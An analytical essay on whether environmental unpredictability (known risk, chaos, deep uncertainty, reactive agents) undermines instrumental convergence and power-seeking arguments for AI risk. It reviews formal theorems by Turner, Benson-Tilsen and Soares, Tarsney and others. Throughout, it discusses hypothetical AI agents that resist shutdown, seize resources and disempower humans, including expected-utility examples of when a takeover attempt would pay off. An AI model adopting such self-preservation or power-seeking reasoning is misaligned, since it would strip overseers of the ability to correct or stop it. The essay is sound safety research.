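# Does an Unpredictable Environment Undermine Instrumental Convergence Arguments for AI Risk?

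## The argument and the kinds of unpredictability that bear on it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with a wide range of final goals (things they value for their own sake) have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals (things they pursue because they help with something else). *Instrumental Convergence*, a web supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offers the comparison that drivers with very different destinations nearly all stop for fuel. If survival, resources and power are similarly useful to AI systems with very different goals, then a capable enough system could come into conflict with people even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. This is one of the leading arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

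Most discussion of the instrumental convergence argument concerns the agent's goals, but the argument also depends on the world in which the agent acts. A plan to gain power must have a fair chance of working, and the agent must have a rough idea of that chance before it starts. Accidents, turbulent weather and the actions of billions of people make it unclear whether either condition holds.

### From harmless goals to conflict

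The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008. It describes "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it gives a very low score to any action that lets people do so. It will therefore try to prevent them from turning it off, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death. The robot also has reason to acquire resources, because space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and nothing in the goal of playing chess gives it a reason to care whom it hurts in getting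 them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use money to buy chess books and tutors.

Later writers mostly discuss the version of the argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal could be, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

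The mention of situations makes this a claim about environments as well as minds, and Bostrom described environments in which the usual reasons for pursuing convergent goals weaken or disappear. An agent without the technology to gather resources easily may find that gathering them is not worth the effort. An agent that starts after its rivals have secured everything within reach may have nothing left to gather. One with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom also conceded that when a superintelligence is unsure whether other powerful superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, contains the same qualification in general form. An agent that cares only about its goal will drop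 a convergent strategy in any situation where another plan serves the goal better.

Together, the two theses suggest how a machine could come into conflict with people. In many situations, a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi would have a reason to acquire unlimited matter and energy and to eliminate threats to itself. Humans might be threats, and their bodies and surroundings contain matter it could use. The machine might cooperate with people until it expects to get more digits by destroying the human species. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom went further and wrote that he could see the outlines of an argument that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. The philosopher Gallow observes in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom hedged most of these claims and never formulated the argument carefully.

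Joe Carlsmith formulated a careful version of the argument in six steps, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes as the leading version. According to this argument, by 2070 (1) it will be feasible to build powerful AI agents, and (2) there will be strong incentives to build them. (3) It will be much harder to build agents whose goals suit us than agents whose goals do not but that still look attractive enough to deploy. (4) Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, (5) the problem will grow until humanity has lost all control, and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports two of these steps. It is the main reason to expect misaligned agents to seek power (step 4), and it is also a reason to think alignment is difficult (step 3), because it is hard to find useful goals that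 power would not help achieve.

### Having power and trying to get it

Gallow distinguishes two claims that Bostrom's statement of the thesis combines. The value claim is that having power or resources would help with most final goals. The pursuit claim is that agents with most final goals would try to get power or resources, given what they would have to give up and risk. Bostrom infers the pursuit claim from the value claim, which is a bad inference. Being a billionaire would help most people get most of what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take time they would rather spend on other things and they would probably fail. Whether an agent will pursue something also depends on what it would have to give up, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails, and what else it could do.

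The value claim is easier to establish than the pursuit claim, and on some definitions of power it is trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without drawbacks, power is worth having, but so is anything else that is useful and has no drawbacks. If it means having more options, the value claim is less certain than it looks, because more options take longer to consider, and having more of them than one's neighbours can breed resentment. Under either definition, a prediction that AI systems will disempower people has to rest on the pursuit claim, because it is a prediction about behaviour.

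Defenders of the thesis have noticed the gap too. In Arbital's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco and is better than staying at home, but that does not show you will buy it, because a $400 ticket would also get you there. The entry suggests that the gap is small for very general strategies, because "don't acquire resources" is unlikely to be the best plan for most goals. That is plausible unless acquiring resources is difficult or dangerous, in which case doing without them may well be the better plan.

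One reply to Gallow is that a superintelligence would acquire resources at much lower cost than humans do, and so would be more willing to pursue them. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so assuming low costs means assuming something about the agent's desires, contrary to the orthogonality thesis. This seems right for costs such as lost time or effort, but less so for the chance of failure, which depends on the agent's abilities and the world and hardly at all on what the agent wants. A more capable agent would presumably fail less often. How much less often depends on how well any agent, however capable, could foresee the results of a plan, so the unpredictability of the world is relevant here.

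Thorstad draws the same distinction under the names Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, with a different example. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, out of regard for other people, fairness and the rule of law. Drawbacks and risks deter the would-be billionaire, while other values deter Thorstad. An unpredictable environment can directly change the drawbacks and risks of an action, but it does not give an agent scruples that it lacks.

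Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe needs a third, stronger claim: a wide range of agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An agent that pursues power may pursue only a little of it, as most people do when they work for a salary. Few people rob banks, and fewer still try to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail and partly because the prospect does not appeal to them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that it may be of limited use for prediction, because one often cannot say which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing something about its final goals. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute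 power. It therefore matters a good deal whether any agent ever has such a chance.

### Choosing between lotteries

Nearly all of this literature assumes that a rational agent facing uncertain results maximises expected utility. The agent does not choose an outcome directly. It chooses a lottery, which is a probability distribution over outcomes. To find the expected utility of an act *A*, multiply the value the agent places on each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if it does *A*, and add up the results:

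EU(*A*) = Σ P(outcome, given *A*) × U(outcome)

The agent then takes the act with the highest total.

An invented example shows how this separates the value claim from the pursuit claim. An AI system runs a factory and values only the number of machine parts it makes, with each part counting equally. If it carries on as usual, it will make 100 parts. It could instead try to take over the factory next door. If it succeeds, it will make 300 parts, but if it fails, the owners will shut it down and it will make none. With a one-in-two chance of success, the expected output from trying is 0.5 × 300 = 150 parts, so the system tries. With a one-in-four chance, the expected output is 75 parts, so it does not. The second factory would triple the system's output in both cases, so the value claim holds regardless of the odds, but the pursuit claim holds only when the chance of success is above one in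 three.

The example also extends to the catastrophic degree. Suppose the system could also try to seize every factory in the country, which would yield 3,000 parts if it worked and nothing if it failed. Because the payoff is so large, a small change in a small probability of success can change which option is best. At a 2 percent chance of success the plan is worth 60 parts, less than doing nothing, but at 6 percent it is worth 180, more than either of the alternatives above.

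Randomness alone need not change the system's choices. If carrying on as before yields either 50 or 150 parts on the toss of a coin, its expected utility is still 100. But the choices depend on the system's goal as well as the odds, and they can change if extra parts matter less to the system the more it has. Suppose its utility is the square root of the number of parts. The certain 100 parts are then worth 10, and an even chance of 300 or nothing is worth about 8.7, so a system that would have gone after the neighbouring factory now leaves it alone.

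Whether real AI systems will choose this way is disputed. Omohundro expects them to, citing a theorem from economics that an agent can lose resources for nothing in return if it does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving from one city to the next forever. Bostrom is more reserved, because an agent with somewhat incoherent probabilities loses little if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker who would exploit them. Still, even critics of instrumental convergence mostly argue in terms of expected utility.

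### Four kinds of unpredictability in the world

The factory system knew its odds exactly. This is known risk, the simplest kind of unpredictability, in which the agent can assign a definite probability to each outcome. The agent includes these probabilities when it calculates expected utility, and they can make seeking power less attractive, as a low chance of success did above. But known risk can also give an agent a reason to acquire resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification, so it could use extra resources to check. Each check achieves less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking, and keep acquiring resources to do so, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. If it could be certain of its results,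 it would no longer have this reason to acquire more. A little uncertainty can therefore lead an agent with a modest goal to seek resources without limit, but only if doing so doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

Chaos is the rapid growth of small differences in starting conditions, and it requires no randomness. Even when a system follows exact laws that an observer knows, detailed prediction fails after a while because nobody can measure the starting point precisely enough. In pinball, a standard example, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*. At that rate, six collisions turn an error of a thousandth of a millimetre into one of more than 1.5 centimetres. Averages often remain predictable when the details do not. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts,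 a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the example of weather, where past records support statistical predictions for dates well beyond the range of any forecast. An agent that knows such statistics faces known risk, but it is worse off if the statistics themselves drift chaotically.

Such an agent may face deep uncertainty, meaning that it has no good reason to adopt any single set of probabilities. This is different from knowing that a plan is unlikely to succeed. For example, nobody has tried anything like the plan to seize every factory in the country, and the evidence might fit a 2 percent chance of success as well as a 6 percent chance. If the agent should go ahead at 6 percent but not at 2 percent, maximising expected utility gives no answer until it adds a best guess or some other rule for choosing. One would most expect this problem with first attempts at drastic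 actions, which are also the actions that the argument for catastrophe is about.

The remaining kind of unpredictability comes from other agents, who react. Unlike a storm, a stock market may change course because somebody has forecast it. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive" rather than as merely chaotic. People look for patterns in prices and trade on them, which changes the patterns. People might likewise learn from an AI system's early moves in a bid for power and block its later ones. Gallow uses this point against the argument for catastrophe. A plan to get rid of humans might depend delicately on how they respond, and so might leave more to chance than the alternatives. An agent that dislikes leaving things to chance might therefore not favor such a plan, even if a world without humans would be more predictable.

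The difficulty of predicting human reactions can also support the case for AI risk. If Anyone Builds It argues that a superintelligence would prefer plans that are likely to work, and so would prefer fast plans, which leave less time for something to go wrong, and plans in which other agents make few or no decisions. If people are hard to predict, moving against them is risky, but a superintelligence also has a reason to make their choices irrelevant. Which consideration is stronger depends on how risky making their choices irrelevant would be, and neither source quantifies that risk.

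Real plans would usually involve several of these kinds of unpredictability at once. A system that tried to take over a power grid would have to deal with equipment that fails at known rates, weather it could not forecast a month ahead, and engineers trying to stop it. It would also be attempting something without precedent.

### An unpredictable agent is a different matter

People sometimes argue that a superintelligent system would be so far beyond us that nobody can know what it would do, and so nobody has grounds for predicting that it would seek power. This objection concerns our ability to predict the AI, while the four kinds of unpredictability above concern the AI's ability to predict its world.

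Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, reply that unpredictable plans can still serve predictable subgoals. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. As Arbital notes, you would have to be as good at chess as Deep Blue to know exactly where it would move. Yet the stronger the program, the more confident you can be that it will win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think the same holds for a capable agent pursuing a fixed goal. We could not guess its particular actions, but we could expect it to preserve itself, keep its goal and gather resources, because each of these is a very broad class of strategies. Bostrom had made much the same point, that we can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent goals but not how it will do so.

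This seems a sound answer to the objection about our own ignorance, since we often predict what able people will achieve without being able to predict how. But the example is persuasive partly because it uses chess, where the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and chance plays no part. Under those conditions, greater skill very reliably leads to victory. AI Impacts compares chess with pinball, where no human or machine can plan a shot through more than a few bounces. A machine could still beat a human at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. So the inference that a very capable AI will get what it wants assumes an environment where skill reliably leads to success.

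The formal model in the same paper by Benson-Tilsen and Soares makes the assumption visible. They divide the universe into regions, and in each region the present state and the agent's action together determine exactly one next state. The agent chooses, from all its available strategies, the one with the best outcome. They argue that, under quite general conditions, such an agent will tend to seize whatever resources it can, because extra resources only add to its options and so never hurt it. They allow for the fact that gathering resources can use some up, and their argument is clearest for what they call a "cheap lunch", a way of gathering resources that replaces whatever it consumes, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them. Because nothing in the model happens by chance, a cheap lunch never consumes more than expected, and the agent never has to consider the probability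 that a bid for power will fail.

The argument makes three claims that unpredictability could affect: that power and resources would help with most final goals, that agents with most final goals would seek them, and that these agents would do so on a scale that could disempower humanity. Known risk, chaos, deep uncertainty and the reactions of other agents may each bear on a different claim, and may strengthen it as easily as weaken it.

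## What the power-seeking theorems assume about the environment

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a deterministic model, but the best-known proof that most goals favour gaining power can include chance. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) compares actions by counting the goals for which each one is best. It shows that in certain environments, actions that keep more options open tend to be best for more goals. Most later theorems build on this one, so it matters how unpredictable an environment can be while the theorem still holds.

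### How the theorems measure power

The model is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. Each state carries a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, says how much a reward one step later counts. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and Turner and colleagues use optimal policies, those with the highest expected discounted reward, as a stand-in for highly intelligent behaviour. (Tarsney works instead with finite decision trees and utilities over final outcomes.)

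To separate what the agent can do from what it wants, they record how often each policy visits each state, with later visits counting for less:

f(s) = Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

A policy's visit distribution lists its discounted visits to each state. The policy's value is the sum of each state's reward times the discounted visits to that state. The set of visit distributions available from a state therefore describes the agent's options there, whatever its goal.

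A state's power is then the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from that state:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\* is the value of the best policy for a reward function R, and E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front turns a total into something like an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

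The result depends on the distribution of reward functions one averages over. If the distribution contained only the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by counting permutations. They start with a reward function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible way. "Most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for every starting function, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the first action as favour the second.

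*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the count with Pac-Man. The player can die to a nearby ghost, or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four.

### Two rooms and a shutdown

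In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Once inside a room, it cannot leave. Each room has an entry and two further positions. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of these positions or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in the lower position but must move out of the upper one immediately.

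Everything the agent can do in the left room has a counterpart in the right room, where it can also do more. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. A position in the right room has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. At γ = 0.99, the lower position on the left has power of about 0.58, because the agent can collect a high reward from the upper position only every other step.

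The theorem generalises this. Suppose the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent can reach those states only by taking one of the two actions now. Then for most reward functions the action with more options is at least as likely to be optimal. The proof swaps the rewards of matching states, which turns any reward function that favours the action with fewer options into one that favours the action with more. The theorem holds at every discount factor.

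"Most" is weaker here than it sounds, because it allows ties. Of the goals that value only one of the example's eight states, three lead the agent right, three lead it left, and one leads it to shut down. The last values only the starting point and leaves the agent indifferent. Right and left are therefore tied among these goals, and each is favored over shutdown by three to one. Right has a lead over left only among goals that value several states.

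The paper's general result on avoiding shutdown applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time, which is the limit as the discount factor γ approaches 1. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, and shutting down leaves it just one place to end up. In the example, for smaller γ and rewards drawn from a uniform distribution, the chance that going right beats shutting down is 1/2 + γ/6, or about 66.5 percent at γ = 0.99.

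An appendix shows that the option leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In a small environment, going north leaves three possible endpoints, while going north-east leaves only two of those three but reaches them sooner. Going north leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3), but going north-east is optimal with probability 2/3, because the best endpoint is usually one of the two it reaches sooner. So even in this model, the pursuit claim does not follow from the value claim.

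### What the theorems allow and what the agent knows

All these results allow chance transitions. Turner and colleagues use an example without chance only for clarity. But a copy must also match in its probabilities, and they acknowledge that "irregular stochasticity" can make their conditions hard to satisfy. If moving between the two positions failed one time in ten on the right but never on the left, the right room would no longer contain an exact copy of the left. The theorem would then not apply, even though the best choice might hardly change.

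The theorems also assume that the agent knows the probabilities, or at least behaves as if it did, so they cover known risk but not deep uncertainty. No agent can reliably follow an optimal policy without information about what its actions do. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) shows that if every possible set of transition rules is equally likely beforehand, an optimal policy for any non-constant reward carries exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is the number of states and m the number of actions. With a thousand states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits.

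Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that some policy would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In their example, one branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find, while the other leads to three, two of which can each be reached only by a single action among an astronomically large number. The second branch has more power by the original definition, though an agent still exploring would in practice get more from the first. They therefore define a second measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows about instead of the best possible policy. If the agent chooses at random, its power at the start is the average value of one draw from the reward distribution. If it knows how to reach three of the five outcomes, its power is the average of the best of three draws, and with full knowledge,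 the best of five. For uniform rewards, these values are 0.5, 0.75 and about 0.83. By this measure, an agent can gain power just by learning about its environment.

### Adding random jumps

A simple kind of noise shows what happens to the theorems when the probabilities are known. Suppose that at each step, with probability ε, the world jumps to a uniformly random state whatever the agent did. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply. The value of a state under a given policy is then

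V(s) = R(s) + γ(1 − ε) × E[V(next state)] + γε × V̄

where the expectation uses the ordinary rules and V̄ is the average value of all the states. The last term is the same in every state and for every action, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another. What remains is the equation for a world without jumps and with discount factor γ(1 − ε). A policy does affect V̄, but this creates no conflict, because the policy that is best from every state in the jump-free world also has the highest average. The best policy in the noisy world is therefore the best policy of the noiseless one for a less patient agent.

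With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the new discount factor is 0.9405. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), falls from 100 steps to about 17. Raising γ cannot restore the longer horizon, because even an agent that did not discount the future at all would behave as if its horizon were 1/ε, or 20 steps.

The jumps make every state reachable from every other, which violates a condition of the option-counting theorem. But the theorem applies to the equivalent noiseless world and holds at every discount factor, so most goals still favour the action with more options under this kind of noise.

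Adding jumps hardly changes the choice in the two-room example. The chance that going right beats shutting down drops only from 66.5 percent to 65.7 percent, because the attractive positions are just two steps away. But the amount at stake drops sharply. Averaged over goals, being in the right room rather than shut down is worth 16.5 units of future reward without jumps and about 2.6 with them. For a goal with these average stakes, an agent that had to give up 5 units of reward to avoid shutdown would do so without jumps but not with them.

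Frequent jumps reduce the value of slow plans more than that of quick ones. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and the conjecture does not cover an agent facing frequent jumps, which effectively lower γ. Suppose the factory system from the previous section could triple its output permanently, but only by halting production while it took over the neighbouring factory. At γ = 0.99, the takeover is worthwhile if it takes up to 109 steps. With the jumps, the limit is 17. A step could be a second or a year, so what matters is how many jumps to expect before a plan yields its benefit. By this reckoning, frequent jumps are a much better defence against a slow accumulation of resources than against a quick move to avoid being switched off.

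The derivation works even if the jumps are not uniform, as long as their probability and destinations don't depend on where the agent is or what it does. This is still a demanding assumption, because real accidents are more common in some places than in others, and an agent with resources can often protect itself against them.

Another unrealistic assumption is that a jump can undo shutdown. Suppose an agent values one position in the right room at 1, shutdown at 0.9 and everything else at 0. With γ = 0.99 and no jumps, it goes right. It still goes right with the jumps described above, because they would throw it out of either state equally often. If shutdown is permanent, so that jumps can put the agent there but never bring it back, shutting down is worth about 88 units and going right about 78. The agent then shuts itself down, because shutdown is the only state that jumps can't throw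 it out of. Goals that rank shutdown last would still favour avoiding it, but with permanent shutdown the noisy world is no longer equivalent to any quiet one, and the general theorem gives no answer.

### Regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. The agent assigns resources to regions of its universe, which makes more actions available there, and its utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions' final states. Their central theorem covers a region whose state the agent does not care about. Suppose the region offers a "cheap lunch", a way to extract resources that returns at least as many as it uses, and these resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region. Another theorem extends this to regions the agent does care about, if the gain elsewhere is larger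 than anything it could lose there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent wants to set as many bits as possible to 1, and bits in some regions count for more than others. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, which ruins the bit permanently, and it can spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. If it gives no weight to the region where people live, it burns essentially everything there, as long as enough bits elsewhere need flipping. If it gives that region some weight, it sets some bits there to 1 and burns the rest, which the inhabitants probably wouldn't want either. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think a powerful agent would probably find Earth worth the trouble, since each square metre of land receives on the order of ten million joules of sunlight a day.

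If actions in this model could fail, the effect would depend on what the agent loses by failing. If burning a bit released energy only half the time, the agent would still burn every bit in a region it did not care about, because it has no other use for them. But if each attempt used one unit of energy and returned two when it worked, the agent would try only if the chance of success were above one half. An agent indifferent to people therefore has one less reason not to take their resources, but it still risks wasting its own.

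The model also assumes that only the final state counts, so delay does not make the agent worse off. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that assuming an agent can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming it is more or less omniscient. Their agent stands outside the universe it acts on, so they can represent its destruction only artificially. The model can include other agents only if the first agent has some general way of predicting how its actions will turn out in regions that contain them, and human resistance might prevent such prediction.

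Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects mainly to the goals in this model. He finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent indifferent to people would treat them badly, and argues that designers could give the human region a large weight. They could also make the agent risk-averse or cap its utility, so that drastic transfers would be less attractive. The bits example partly answers this objection, because a large weight leads the agent to bring resources into the region but use them to create what it considers a good state. Whether its idea of a good state is close enough to ours is a question about alignment, which randomness in the environment does not settle.

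### Divided worlds and redrawn ones

Turner has also given an example in which power over people is of no use to an AI. People live in one half of a universe, and the AI is in the other. The people choose the AI's utility function at the start, and after that the two halves cannot influence or communicate with each other. The AI might well have a bad goal, and it might gather every resource in its own half. But it has no reason to disempower the people if it chooses actions by the effects they cause and the value of one half does not depend on what happens in the other.

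This example shows that bad goals and great intelligence are not enough to produce a conflict. The environment must also give the AI a way to gain something from people or a reason to fear them. Complete unpredictability could have a similar effect, because an AI with no idea which of its actions would increase its control over people could not prefer any of them for that reason. Our world is not divided like this, and people's reactions are not that hard to predict, so the example is an extreme case.

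In a dispute on an AI alignment forum, a critic argued that the theorems depend on what one chooses to count as a state. Suppose a student writes down every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the model includes the blog's contents in the state. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different state, so the diagram of the world becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, except at states where everything has ended. The critic concluded that all states then have the same power.

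Turner replies in *MDPs are not subjective* that the modeller does not get to choose the states. They are determined by how the agent encodes its observations and actions, together with how the world works. In Pac-Man, the agent sees a single screen when a ghost kills it, so its goals must treat that screen as one outcome, even if a modeller pretends it is "5 googolplex different terminal states". If goals could assign those states different values, most goals would favour dying. Turner's reply seems right for Pac-Man. For an AI acting in the physical world, the states depend on which encoding its designers use, and we don't yet know that for future systems.

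Chaos makes the critic's point more pressing. The effects of small actions grow, so different choices may almost never lead back to the same arrangement of atoms. Counting atomic states could therefore fail to show the convergence that we would see by counting larger-scale states, such as those of rooms or factories. It could still show convergence on survival, because a destroyed agent makes no further choices and so creates no further branches. Also, few goals that anyone would give an AI concern the exact position of atoms. The same post mentions another source of unpredictability, a gamma ray that might hit the computer running the game, but Turner does not think this is worth modelling over the time it takes to train a policy. Such events would be harder to leave out over the life of a plan to control the world.

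### Thorstad's objections to the count

In the 2026 paper, Thorstad makes three objections to using these theorems in the argument for catastrophe. One, premise shifting, is that the argument needs agents that would disempower humanity, whereas the theorems concern agents that keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues define power as just being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent whose goal is to save the whales would want that too. Drawing on Gallow, Thorstad adds that getting rid of people might itself close off options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

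Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when or whether power-seeking policies tend to disempower others, and that their results do not prove superintelligent agents will seek power. Still, an agent that resists being switched off has removed one of the main safeguards against its other mistakes. Whether this leads to catastrophe depends partly on the agent's goals and partly on its environment, namely whether people stand in its way and whether it could remove them at an acceptable risk.

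Another objection imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does nothing except, say, count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Thorstad sees a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, we have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead treat all its states as much the same, then the number of states in a region is a poor guide to what agents will choose, which also weakens the original argument that they would avoid shutdown.

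Turner's reply about the ghost screens answers part of this objection. How many states Dreamland contains depends on what the agent's goals can distinguish, and if they could distinguish a million kinds of sheep-counting, most goals would favour going there. Thorstad's second alternative is more damaging, because realistic goals do not assign unrelated values to every state. An agent that wants to make machine parts gets none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. But it also gets none when shut down, so the informal argument for avoiding shutdown survives, because it depends on what the goal requires and very little on the number of states.

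The remaining objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". Suppose an agent in the two-room example values shutdown at 3 and nothing else at more than 2. Most permutations of its rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the rewards it has, and the permutations don't show that it could easily have had different ones. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and this preference is not merely luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the possible actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that Thorstad would commit one.

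Assuming i.i.d. or shuffled rewards makes the proofs easier, but AI developers don't choose rewards this way. This objection is about where goals come from, so it would apply equally in a perfectly predictable world. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good reward functions, and reply only that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that agents are optimal. They require only that changing the settings of a decision procedure can redirect it from one set of outcomes to a larger set. If each setting that leads to the smaller set has n distinct variants that lead to the larger one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set. This result covers agents that learn in environments they cannot fully observe, so the agents need not know the dynamics. But the condition is so broad that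 a procedure that picks one of Pac-Man's three endings at random also satisfies it, since two of the three involve staying alive, and nobody would call that seeking power in a worrying sense.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, come closer to answering Thorstad, because they count only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. They imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Swapping a goal's reward for shutdown with its reward for another state that never occurred in training doesn't change the agent's training behaviour, so training cannot rule out the swapped goal. If there are n suitable states that the agent could keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour carrying on, or 90 percent when n is nine. To turn this into a probability, they assume that training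 picks one of the compatible goals at random, which is the assumption Thorstad would reject.

A state is suitable for this result only if the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to it. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, the state can be up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99. The random jumps described above cut this to 46 steps, so fewer states may qualify. The proof also assumes that the new situation never leads back to anything the agent saw in training. If jumps also happened during training, they would take the agent to states it would otherwise never have visited, leaving fewer rewards free to swap.

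## How random noise changes what power is worth

Random jumps leave many choices in a Markov decision process unchanged but make them matter less. Tarsney uses a more general model, in which the agent can rank final outcomes in any way. The model has no discount factor, so noise can't make the agent less patient, and the effect of noise on power itself is easier to see.

### Power as a set of lotteries

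In Tarsney's model, an agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent chooses the path at some branching points, and chance determines it at the others, with fixed probabilities. A strategy specifies what the agent does at each of its choices, which can include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent has more power at a given point in the tree when the set of lotteries it can still bring about is larger. With three outcomes, the possible lotteries form a triangle whose corners are the certain outcomes, and the lotteries available to the agent form a region of that triangle.

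To represent ignorance about the agent's final goal, Tarsney generates its utility function at random. Any distribution works if it treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent then chooses between two positions in the tree. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it always chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

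The simplest way to define a "larger" set is by inclusion, so that position A gives more power than position B if A offers every lottery that B offers and some others. Power in this sense is strictly convergent. The agent can't do worse at A, so we only need to show that it does better for some goals. Because the agent can mix any two lotteries by tossing a coin, the set of lotteries B offers has no dents or holes, and a straight line can separate it from any lottery that only A offers. That line corresponds to a utility function that ranks the extra lottery above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions do the same, and together they have a positive probability. Convergence isn't absolute, because the agent's favourite lottery may be available from both positions.

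A more demanding definition, interiority, requires B's region to lie strictly inside A's, so that A extends the agent's options in every direction. More money or computing power might do this. Power in this sense is absolutely convergent, because the agent can always improve on its favourite lottery at B by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, and the improved lottery is still available at A.

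Tarsney applies both definitions to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it more power by inclusion, and usually by interiority as well.

Few real choices meet either condition, because most actions close off some possibilities while opening others. Tarsney therefore also allows relabelling, much as Turner and colleagues do. Under this definition, called permuted inclusion, option A gives more power than option B if A offers a relabelled copy of B's lotteries and some others. Power in this sense is only weakly convergent. Suppose one option gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and another lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping X and Y turns the first option's lottery into one of the second's, so the second option gives more power.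 But every agent that prefers X to Y takes the first option and every agent with the opposite preference takes the second, so a random agent is equally likely to take either.

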